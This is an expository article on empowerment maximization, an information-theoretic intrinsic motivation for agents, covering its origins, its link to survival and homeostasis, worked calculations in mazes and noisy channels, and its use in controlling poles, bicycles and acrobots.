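# Empowerment maximization and the drive to stay alive

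## The proposal and the problem it answers

Empowerment measures how much an agent can change what it will later perceive. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a figure in a simulated maze. In a given state, the agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions could send to its later sensor readings. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. They proposed that an agent with no particular task should choose actions that lead to states where empowerment is high, a rule called empowerment maximization. An agent that can no longer affect anything it senses has zero empowerment, so the rule seems to give a machine something like an animal's aversion to death, although nobody has programmed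 it to value its survival. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the idea to several agents that share no goal.

### An agent without a task

Christoph Salge and Cornelius Glackin later took up the work with Polani. In *Empowerment* (2013), the three start by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. They can hardly have reached that answer by comparing how long they would live, or how many children they would have, with and without a corkscrew. Salge and colleagues infer that people use some internal proxy for that impossible calculation. They suspect that it also explains why people would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. They call what these cases share preparedness, meaning that, other things equal, it is good to have options, even before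 knowing what they are for.

Pain works in a similar way. An animal that touches fire feels pain and pulls back, without estimating what burns will do to its life expectancy. On average, this serves survival well enough. Biologists would call the pain the proximate cause of the movement, and the reproductive advantage that pain gave the animal's ancestors the ultimate cause. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) apply this distinction to drives such as curiosity and the need for control in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. They also point out that a mechanism that helps on average can reliably do harm in particular circumstances.

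Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when a person does something for the satisfaction of doing it, not for a later product or reward. Researchers on artificial agents use the term more narrowly, for a drive that an agent can compute from its own interaction with its world, with no reward set for a particular task. Artificial curiosity is an early example. The agent rewards itself for situations it can learn from, which excludes both the fully predictable and the purely random. Such drives depend on the agent's past experience, whereas empowerment depends only on the agent's current state and what it could do from there. An agent in a state of high empowerment may therefore stay there even when it has nothing new to learn.

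The usual way to give an artificial agent a task is reinforcement learning. The agent goes round a perception-action loop: it senses, acts, changes the world and senses again. Its policy is the rule that takes it from what it senses to what it does next. A reward function, which a designer normally writes, attaches a number to states or actions, and the agent tries to collect a large total. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the expected value of

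r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this sum. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If γ is 0.99 it is worth 100, so a higher discount factor makes for a more far-sighted agent.

Death is usually modeled here as an absorbing state, which no action can leave. The mathematics doesn't make such a state bad in itself, so whether an agent avoids it depends on the rewards. If the state gives no reward and the agent could earn 1 per step elsewhere, with γ at 0.9, the agent loses 10 by entering it, and the optimal policy is to keep away. If the designer instead gives the agent −1 per step to hurry it along, staying alive is worth −10 and the absorbing state is worth 0, so the optimal policy is to get there as fast as possible. Without a reward function,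 all policies are equally good, and the agent has no more reason to avoid a cliff than to walk off it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, add that most training setups make death matter even less by returning the agent to the start when it reaches such a state. They reserve the word "mortal" for agents that face states from which no outside reset will rescue them.

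### What an organism has that the agent lacks

A living thing cannot be neutral about its own continuation for long. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas began his account of life with metabolism. An organism keeps its form while constantly replacing its matter. Unlike a stone, it therefore does not depend on any particular matter, but it must keep finding new matter or cease to exist. Jonas called this "needful freedom". The condition is also called precariousness, because the system falls apart unless its own activity keeps renewing it. A robot left without power for a month is the same robot when the power comes back, but a mouse that stops metabolizing for an hour is dead.

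Jonas went further and described the organism's continued striving to preserve itself as "self-concern", according to EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, criticizes him for applying the word "freedom" to organisms and for leaving reproduction out of his account. Others have accused Jonas of projecting human inwardness onto nature, a charge that *Encounter and Otherness* finds partly misguided. These objections do not refute his central factual claim that organisms must act to go on existing.

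Physiology has a measurable version of the drive to stay alive. Organisms keep internal quantities such as body temperature, blood sugar and acidity within limits, which biologists call homeostasis. A homeostatic drive is a drive to keep specific quantities like these within their set limits. The limits matter because an organism cannot recover from some conditions. A system is viable while it stays within the conditions that let it continue to exist, and its viability boundary is the limit beyond which it cannot keep itself going.

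Critics of artificial intelligence influenced by the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger, consider this the important difference. They argue that things matter to people because people have bodies, needs and lives that can go badly. A machine with no such stake, on their view, can process any fact without the fact mattering to it, and a reward function only records what matters to the designer. Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Polani, also draw on Heidegger and start from similar premises, but they conclude that engineers should build agents that can break and die, with a drive toward empowerment to keep them going.

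### The 2005 proposal

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that designers of adaptive systems have to make a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for every system and task. They considered homeostasis, nature's common solution, only half general. Its mechanism is the same everywhere, since a variable's departure from its normal range indicates which way the organism should move. But the choice of variables evolved separately in different groups of organisms, and an engineer who copies the mechanism still has to pick the variables by hand.

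In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave a biological reason to look for something more general. A single wrong action can kill, and populations are finite and often remarkably small, so deaths alone seem to provide too little feedback for natural selection to adapt a species' behavior to every situation. Klyubin and his colleagues conjectured that some function gives individuals feedback while they are still alive. Such a function would help them survive and would speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, the map from an organism's traits to its reproductive success.

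Their candidates were utility functions specific to each creature. A bacterium does better where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money in the bank. In each case, having more of the quantity gives the creature more options. The bacterium can swim to more places before it starves, the chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and the person has more activities within reach. Othello offered another hint, since strategy in the game improved sharply once players grasped the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

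Counting moves is too crude in general, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results at different times. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if the results all look the same to it, whereas an agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and tell them apart, has two futures to choose from. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. They treated the agent as sending messages to itself, with its actions as the signal, the world as the channel and its sensors as the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the most information it can carry across all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

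Perception is an essential part of the definition. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. They were following the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there.

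Salge and colleagues describe the proposal as local, universal and task-independent. *Local* means that the agent needs to know only how its nearby surroundings respond to its actions, without a map of the whole world or an endless record of the past. *Universal* means that the same definition applies to any agent and any world that can be described with probabilities, so values remain comparable even after the agent's body changes. *Task-independent* means that the calculation uses no goal or external reward.

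Each of these claims needs a qualification. An agent computes its own empowerment from its model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the value will be wrong too. The formula is universal, but the user still has to make choices, most importantly the horizon (the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers). And because empowerment is task-independent, it counts useful and useless options equally.

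*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) gives empowerment a more modest role in biology than the word "universal" suggests. Empowerment might guide behavior where more specific drives have not yet formed, and a preference that proved useful might then "crystallize" into a drive of its own. On this account, hunger may have developed from empowerment-seeking, so the two do not compete.

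### Forerunners

The idea that it is good to have choices is older than the empowerment measure. Salge and colleagues credit the psychologist Oesterreich with the principle that agents should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, which he called "efficiency divergence" (*Effizienzdivergenz* in German). This principle already includes the action and the perception of its result, and mainly lacks a unit of measurement.

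The best-known maxim comes from Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist who became one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991), a talk to family therapists in Paris, he had a personified Ethics advise people to "always try to act so as to increase the number of choices". He meant it as advice to oneself, because he thought that telling others what they shall do is laying down a moral code, not ethics. *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* (Dodig-Crnkovic) recounts that he later wished he had begun the sentence with his own name. *Invitation to Recursioning* (Pangaro) adds that he disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations.

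Klyubin and colleagues summed up their principle as "keep your options open", but their measure counts every distinguishable outcome, arbitrary or not. Dodig-Crnkovic objects on these grounds to a closely related proposal, that agents should maximize the number of future states they can reach. Agents also need criteria for which of the many choices are good, and on her reading, von Foerster expected people to work those out in dialogue with one another.

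Seligman's learned helplessness is the forerunner with experimental support. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the original design. Some dogs could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each had a yoked partner that received the same shocks for the same length of time but could not end them. Other dogs received no shocks. The experimenters later placed the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier ended the shock. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to jump as well as the dogs that had received none, but the yoked partners failed to learn. Because the shocks had been physically identical, the difference came from control.

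Salge and colleagues conclude from this work that people learn to avoid states where their actions have random outcomes or none. The dogs' behavior fits the proposal less well, because after a period without control they did not use it when it returned. Seligman and Maier have also reversed their explanation. They first held that the animals learned they had no control. After later studies of rats' brains, Baratta and colleagues hold that prolonged shock produces the passivity by itself, and that an animal learns, when it can, that it does have control, which then reduces the reaction.

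The revision fits empowerment fairly well, because a drive toward control seems more likely in a brain that detects control than in one that detects only its absence. Having control also helped animals later, since dogs that could stop the shocks at first still learned to jump the barrier after a further series they could not stop. But control did not prevent every effect of the shocks. Rats that could stop them lost as much of their taste for sugar, and reduced their daily running as much, as rats that could not.

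### Three hypotheses

By 2013, researchers had made various claims, some only implicit, about what empowerment explains, and Salge and colleagues sorted them into three hypotheses. They say that neither their review nor the work on empowerment in general is a conclusive argument for any of the three. They also acknowledge that the hypotheses may be worded too generally to test until someone applies them to a specific scenario.

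The behavioral hypothesis holds that evolution has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment. This would include avoiding death, since Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with the agent's death. They mention a stronger version, in which animals actually compute their empowerment, for completeness but do not propose it for living things. To support the weaker version, they would want evidence that empowerment produces lifelike behavior in simulation, helps predict what real animals do, and is high in the states that people prefer. Such tests can count against the hypothesis more easily than they can establish it, because an animal driven only by hunger, fear and curiosity would also avoid dead ends and could look much the same from the outside.

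According to the evolutionary hypothesis, adaptation raises the empowerment of the organisms it shapes. Sensors and nervous systems use energy, so a sensor that picks up nothing the animal can influence is a waste, and so is a limb whose effects the animal cannot perceive. Fish that live in permanent darkness, for example, tend to lose their eyes. One way to test the hypothesis would be to evolve simulated creatures for some unrelated objective and check whether their empowerment rises over the generations. Klyubin and colleagues had already described a case where natural selection and selection for empowerment should have different results. If a creature in the dark can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash is useless. In that case, there is no evident reason why natural selection would preserve either.

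The AI hypothesis is that empowerment can motivate artificial agents without a task, and that the resulting behavior helps with a range of tasks someone might set later. Klyubin and colleagues tried this on a standard control problem, in which a controller normally learns to keep a pole hinged to a cart upright, and gave the system no goal except empowerment. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will not go to the state a designer wants if that state is not a highly empowered one. The agent may also settle somewhere nobody wants. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that gets stuck on a switch because the switch has many settings and responds predictably to every touch.

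## How empowerment is calculated

Calculating the empowerment of a state starts with a table of probabilities. Each row is an action, each column is a sensor reading that the agent might get later, and each entry is the probability of that reading after that action. Information theorists call this table a channel. The rest of the calculation uses a few standard quantities from Shannon's theory to find how much information the choice of action can carry about the later reading.

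### From uncertainty to capacity

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a result is before anyone observes it. If the sensor reading S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A reading with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four equally likely values has 2 bits. A reading that is certain has 0 bits. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a two-valued reading that takes one value three times in four has 0.81 bits.

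Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action A is known, averaged over the actions:

H(S|A) = Σ p(a) H(S|a)

Here H(S|a) is the entropy of the row for action a. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off, and presses each half the time. The lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing which button was pressed removes all of it, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If the buttons are disconnected and the lamp flickers at random, the entropy is still 1 bit, but knowing the button removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 if the bulb has burned out, because the lamp is always off and there is no uncertainty to remove. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action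 Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguishes these two ways of having no empowerment, a world that responds at random and a world that never responds, and points out that in either one, all ways of behaving do equally well at any task.

Mutual information still depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always presses "on" sends nothing, even with working buttons, because the lamp's state is then certain. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all possible distributions p(a). Empowerment is this capacity, calculated for the table that holds in a particular state x:

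E(x) = max over p(a) of I(A;S), starting from x

The distribution that reaches the maximum is used only to score the state, not to choose the agent's actions. A state has the same empowerment whether or not the agent ever uses its options there, just as a telephone line has the same capacity when nobody is talking. Klyubin and colleagues describe the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is its body. An agent that followed the maximizing distribution would act at random, with the probabilities that made its readings most informative about its actions. An empowerment maximizer instead calculates the empowerment of the states it can reach and moves toward one with a high score.

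The probabilities in the table must also describe what actions cause. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random, and an agent always presses the button of the matching color. A table built from a log of the presses and colors would give an empowerment of 1 bit, although the buttons do nothing. Salge and colleagues therefore build the table from interventions, in which something independent of the lamp sets the action and the agent then records what follows. Observation alone is enough only if one can rule out a common cause of the actions and readings, and any influence of the readings on the actions.

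### Counting cells in a maze

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result. Knowing the action then leaves no uncertainty about the reading, H(S|A) is 0, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the reading. That is highest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, which gives

E(x) = log₂ (number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach from x)

Two actions with the same result count as one. Two reachable readings give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit.

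The measure was first tested on a grid where the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. To calculate n-step empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues treat every sequence of n actions as one action and read the sensor only at the end. In an open field the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, at every position in the field.

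The two-step case shows why the definition takes a maximum. There are 25 sequences of two actions but only 13 cells where the agent can end up. Five of the sequences return the agent to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells north. Picking sequences at random would therefore favor some cells over others, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. Choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely raises it to log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, which is the state's empowerment.

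Walls make the scores differ from place to place. Klyubin and colleagues calculated them for a maze of 10 by 10 cells at four horizons:

| Horizon (steps) | Lowest score in the maze | Highest score in the maze | Cells within reach in an open field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) | 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) | 61 |
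| 10 | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) | 221 |

A one-step score of 1 bit means the agent is in a dead end, where it can only stay or go back the way it came. In five steps, an agent can reach 11 cells from the lowest-scoring cell and 46 from the highest-scoring one. An agent that sought higher scores would move from dead ends toward well-connected cells.

### When actions are unreliable

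If an action can have several results, counting is not enough, and one has to search for the best probability distribution over actions. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts from a guess and shifts probability toward the actions whose results differ most from the average.

Take an agent with two actions and a lamp that is off. Waiting leaves the lamp off for certain. Pressing a worn switch turns it on half the time and otherwise does nothing. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

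1. Give both actions a probability of 1/2. The lamp then ends up on with probability 1/4 and off with probability 3/4.
2. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)], which measures how far that action's results depart from the average just found. Waiting gets log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415. Pressing gets ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 0.208.
3. Average the two values, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for the current guess.
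4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Waiting rises to 0.536 and pressing falls to 0.464.
5. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

The next three estimates are 0.317, 0.320 and 0.321 bits. The process settles at 0.322 bits, with waiting at 60 percent and pressing at 40 percent. At that point d(a) is 0.322 for both actions, so moving probability from one to the other would not raise the estimate. The first guess doesn't have to be uniform, but it has to give every action some probability, because each update multiplies the current probability and an action that starts at 0 stays at 0.

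A switch that always worked would give 1 bit. One that works half the time gives only 0.322 bits, equivalent to 1.25 reliable options, because a dark lamp could mean either that the agent waited or that it pressed without success. In a starker example from Capdepuy, each of two actions produces its own result 75 percent of the time and the other's result the rest of the time, which gives the agent only 0.19 bits of empowerment. An empowerment maximizer therefore strongly prefers places where its actions work dependably.

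Noise also means that calculating empowerment requires more computation. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible five-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences. In a deterministic maze, a program can skip the sequences and count the cells the agent can reach. With noise, every sequence may need its own row in the table, so researchers use approximations for large problems.

### What the agent knows about its state

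The score E(x) assumes that the agent knows it is in state x. Capdepuy shows that empowerment can be lower when it doesn't, using a world of three cells in a row where the agent can move left, move right or stay, and its sensor reports its cell. From either end the agent can reach two cells, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From the middle it can reach all three, which gives 1.58 bits. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, every action has two equally likely results. The sensor reading's entropy can be at most 1.58 bits, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the action is known, so the agent's empowerment is 0.58 bits. After moving left twice, it would be certain to be at the left end and would have 1 bit again.

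General, or context-free, empowerment averages the tables of all possible states into one table and calculates a single capacity. State-dependent empowerment calculates a capacity for each state, and these can then be averaged. Contextual empowerment lies between the two and applies to an agent that can tell roughly what situation it is in from its memory and current reading, for instance whether it is in the north or the south of its world. Knowing more never lowers the value, so contextual empowerment is at least as high as the context-free value and at most as high as the state-dependent average. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* points out that an agent needs a context-dependent value to guide its actions, because it has to distinguish between states of its environment before it can choose actions that suit them.

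An agent can also use the gap between these values to find which facts about its surroundings matter. Klyubin and colleagues tried this with a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, lying on a desk. Every two seconds the robot tilted its head to a random angle and recorded a distance with an infrared sensor in its head. The experimenters stood a book in front of it for part of the 1,000 trials. An evolutionary search then looked for a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's own actions and readings, that would raise its empowerment as much as possible. Depending on how finely the researchers divided the angles and distances, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without context, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits with knowledge of whether the book was there. Where the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find memories that gave nearly as much empowerment as that knowledge did.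 The robot's memory therefore came to track the book, although the search had no information about it. The book was the only outside thing that changed, which made the experiment easier.

### Feedback during the sequence

All these calculations measure open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and reads its sensor at the end. In closed-loop empowerment, the agent can also read its sensor along the way and base later actions on what it finds.

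Information about its surroundings can determine whether an agent has any empowerment at all. Suppose two switches control a lamp, which is on when one switch is up and the other is down, and off otherwise. Someone in the next room sets the second switch at random. If the agent must decide whether to flip its own switch without seeing the other, the lamp is on half the time whatever it does, so its empowerment is 0. If it can see the other switch first, it can choose whether the lamp is on, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Capdepuy uses a logic gate with this behavior to illustrate context, which is information the agent has before it starts acting. Feedback, which is information that arrives during the action sequence, helps for the same reason.

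Allowing feedback brings back the problem of the agent that copied the colored lamp. If actions may depend on readings, the two will agree partly because the readings influenced the actions, and ordinary mutual information counts that agreement as control. Capdepuy replaces it with directed information, which the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990. Over a series of actions A₁, A₂, … and the readings S₁, S₂, … that follow them, it is

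I(A→S) = Σₖ I(A₁…Aₖ ; Sₖ | S₁…Sₖ₋₁)

Each term counts only what the actions so far reveal about the newest reading beyond what the earlier readings already revealed. The agent that copies the lamp scores 0, since each press comes after the color it matches and does not affect the next one. Directed information is never larger than mutual information, and the two are equal when there is no feedback. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over all rules that let later actions respond to earlier readings.

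Most of the work up to 2013 used the open-loop version. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would take much more computation. This holds for the maze, because in a deterministic world an agent that knows where it starts can predict every sensor reading along the way, so observing adds nothing. When chance affects what happens between one action and the next, as with the second switch, the open-loop calculation can greatly underestimate what the agent could do.

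### A box that the agent may not perceive

In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues measured how much the scores depend on what the agent can perceive. They put a box in the middle of an open field. In one version the box was fixed and blocked the agent's way, and in the other the agent pushed it along by walking into it. They also varied whether the agent's sensor reported the position of the box. The five-step scores across the field were:

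| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports only the agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor reports the box's position as well | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

Next to a fixed box, the agent can reach about 58 cells instead of 61. Perceiving the box doesn't change this score, because the box never moves. A pushable box that the agent can't perceive doesn't hinder its movement or affect its sensor readings, so the scores are the same as in an empty field. If the agent can perceive the pushable box, two routes to the same cell count as different results when they leave the box in different places. Near the box, the agent can then bring about some 221 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. An agent seeking high scores would therefore avoid the fixed box and go to a pushable one it can perceive.

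The agent with the richer sensor can't do anything the other can't, and the two worlds respond identically. Only the description of the results differs. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two are the same action if only the visible page counts, but different actions if the feeling in the hands counts. One can also define the result as the whole series of readings instead of just the last one, so that different routes to the same end count separately.

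Salge and colleagues treat this dependence on the choice of sensors as useful, because a designer who wants a robot to concentrate on changing its location can calculate empowerment from its location sensor alone. But it weakens the claim that the measure is independent of any task, because whoever selects the sensors decides which differences in the world affect the result, even if nobody writes a goal.

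### Choosing the horizon

The horizon is the other choice left to the user. Anything beyond it has no effect on the score. With a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a room just big enough to let it step once in each direction scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of five steps, the pushable box doesn't affect the score of an agent six or more cells away, so all those distant cells have the same score and an agent there has no reason to go one way rather than another. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator chasing its prey. The chase takes time and energy, so it lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term and raises it only over a horizon long enough to include the meal and the longer life that follows.

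Lengthening the horizon indefinitely doesn't solve the problem. In the 10 by 10 maze, the gap in empowerment between the best and the worst cell is 1.32 bits at one step, 2.12 at two, 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. At 100 steps it is 0. No cell is more than 99 steps from any other, so the agent can reach all 100 cells from wherever it starts. Every cell therefore scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and an agent maximizing empowerment has no reason to prefer one cell to another.

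A sensor that records too much has the same effect. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken, so each sequence of actions has a distinguishable result. Its five-step empowerment is then log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits, both in the worst dead end and at the best junction.

Both cases follow from an upper limit on empowerment, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of sensor readings, whichever is smaller. If the agent reaches the same limit everywhere, its empowerment is the same everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues ran into this when they used a search program to evolve sets of movements for an agent with a 16-state sensor. When the agent could jump only a few cells at a time, its best score ranged from 2.81 to 4 bits, depending on where it started. When it could jump farther, it reached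 4 bits, the sensor's limit, at all six starting places they tried.

All-knowing and all-powerful agents find no structure in the world, and can interact with it meaningfully only through limited figures, as the gods did through the fighters at Troy. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In practice, an empowerment maximizer has preferences only if someone limits its foresight or its senses. How to choose the right limits was still an open question when they wrote.

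In *On Preferred States of Agents*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv suggest that an agent in an unknown world should start with the shortest possible horizon. It should lengthen the horizon, one step at a time, or explore at random only if all its options look alike. The rule takes little computation and avoids the ceiling, but it doesn't help when a short horizon shows some differences between options and misses more important ones farther off.

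### When a local score reflects global position

Results from the maze suggest that a short horizon may be less limiting than it seems. Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average distance to all other cells, which depends on the layout of the whole maze. The two were roughly anti-correlated, so cells with high empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze. An agent could apparently tell from its immediate surroundings whether it was centrally placed.

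Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on two larger deterministic worlds. They represented each world as a graph, with a node for every state and a link for every action that leads from one state to another, and compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure from network analysis. A node's closeness centrality is the inverse of the sum of its shortest distances to all the other nodes, so central nodes score high. Computing it requires the whole graph.

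The first world was the pushable box, with all 419,121 states that the agent could reach in 30 actions, starting on top of the box. At horizons of three, five and seven steps, empowerment rose with centrality while the box was within the agent's reach. Farther away, empowerment was constant although centrality still varied. The highest-scoring state was the starting position on top of the box. The agent can never return there after stepping off, so a high score does not guarantee that the agent can reach a state.

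The second world was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few, a pattern also found in protein interactions and the World Wide Web. Among the more central nodes, empowerment over two steps tracked centrality well, and empowerment over three steps tracked it even better. At longer horizons, up to seven steps, the match worsened for these nodes, because every node in such a network is only a few links from every other and the scores reached their maximum.

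Part of the agreement between empowerment and centrality follows from their definitions. For any cell, the number of cells still out of reach after 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on adds up to the sum of the shortest distances from that cell, because a cell seven steps away is counted seven times, at 0 through 6. Deterministic empowerment at horizon n uses only one of these counts, while centrality uses all of them. The two measures will agree wherever a cell that has many others within a few steps also has many within a few dozen. Anthony and colleagues expected that a version of centrality restricted to nearby nodes would have correlated with the global measure in much the same way. In their view, the advantage of empowerment is that it also works in infinite, noisy and changing worlds, where centrality has no straightforward meaning.

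The correlation therefore depends on the world being similar throughout. Salge and colleagues knew of no general account of when it holds, and noted that worlds where it fails are easy to construct. If one region follows different rules from the rest, the scores outside it don't reflect the difference until the agent is within n steps of the border.

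## From a score to an agent that acts

Empowerment gives each state a score, and an agent needs a further rule to turn scores into behavior. The usual rule is to look one step ahead and take the action whose expected next state has the highest empowerment:

a*(x) = the action a for which Σ p(x′|x, a) E(x′) is largest

Here x is the current state, p(x′|x, a) is the probability that action a leads to the next state x′, and E(x′) is the empowerment of x′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The agent takes the action and repeats the calculation from its new state. Programmers call this rule greedy because it picks the best next step without planning a route.

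The agent moves one step at a time, but it scores each possible next state by looking several steps further. With five actions and a horizon of three steps, there are up to five next states to score, and each score depends on the results of 125 action sequences. The agent therefore needs a model of its local dynamics, which predicts what follows each action in nearby states.

In the grid experiments, the researchers wrote the model, so the agent had the exact rules of its world from the start. That is rarely possible elsewhere. Angles and speeds vary continuously, a robot has to learn how its own body responds, and a camera can produce more images than any program could list.

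### Poles, bicycles and gymnasts

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, dealt with continuous states. A table of probabilities can't have a column for every possible angle, so they estimated each score by Monte Carlo sampling, averaging over 200 random results drawn from the model for each action sequence.

Jung and his colleagues also had to add noise. In a continuous world without noise, every action leads to a slightly different state, so every state scores the maximum. A small random disturbance blurs similar outcomes together. With too little noise, all states still score near the maximum, and with too much, the agent's actions all look alike. They set the noise, the horizon and the length of a time step for each task by trial and error, and had no full explanation of how the three interact.

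Their simplest task was a pole, one meter long and weighing one kilogram, that hung from a motor. The motor could apply at most 5 newton-meters of torque, about half of what it takes to hold the pole out horizontally, so it had to swing the pole back and forth to get it upright. An agent that followed three-step empowerment swung the pole up without detours and balanced it there. It behaved almost identically to the optimal controller for a cost function that penalized every moment away from the upright position, although the agent had no information about that goal.

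The second task used a simulated bicycle that falls if it leans more than 12 degrees. A fallen bicycle is in an absorbing state, so its empowerment is zero. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll speeds. In many of the failures, no controller could have prevented the fall. One failure, close to the point where recovery becomes impossible, came from drawing too few random samples, and drawing more fixed it.

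The hardest task was the acrobot, two linked rods that resemble a gymnast on a high bar who can push only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, the agent swung up into a handstand and held it. Its two basic actions, a full push in either direction, are too crude to hold a handstand, so the researchers added a third, a conventional controller designed to balance the acrobot there. That controller works only very close to the handstand, so the agent had to find its own way up. But by adding the controller, the researchers had already picked out the handstand as a position worth holding.

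In all these runs the agent had the equations of motion. In another experiment with the pole, it had to learn them through Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to examples and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Separate regressions predicted the change in angle and the change in speed for each action. To look several steps ahead, the agent started each prediction from the average result of the one before. This understates the uncertainty, but only slightly over three steps.

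The learning agent reached the upright position after about 250 moves and settled into its final behavior within three 500-step episodes. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that divides the states into a grid and seeks out cells it has not visited. RMAX took 23 episodes on the coarsest grid and 165 on the finest, though it ended with a somewhat better score on the cost function. The drive explains only part of the difference in speed, because the Gaussian-process model generalized from a few examples to nearby states, while RMAX learned each cell separately. RMAX also had to discover the cost function, which was flat everywhere except in a small region around the goal.

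The method does not extend easily to complex bodies. The computation per state grows with the square of the number of action sequences, and the agent must choose from a short list of fixed actions. A robot with many joints would need a list that is far too long.

### Scoring a state from an image

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to go through every possible sensor reading, and a black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the enumeration by calculating a lower bound on empowerment. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so one can ask how much the result reveals about the action. They trained a neural network, called the decoder, to look at a starting state s and a later state s′ and guess which action sequence a led from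 one to the other. Then

I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log₂ q(a|s′, s)]

where q(a|s′, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence the agent really took, and E[…] is the average over the agent's experience. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right, and any error lowers the right-hand side.

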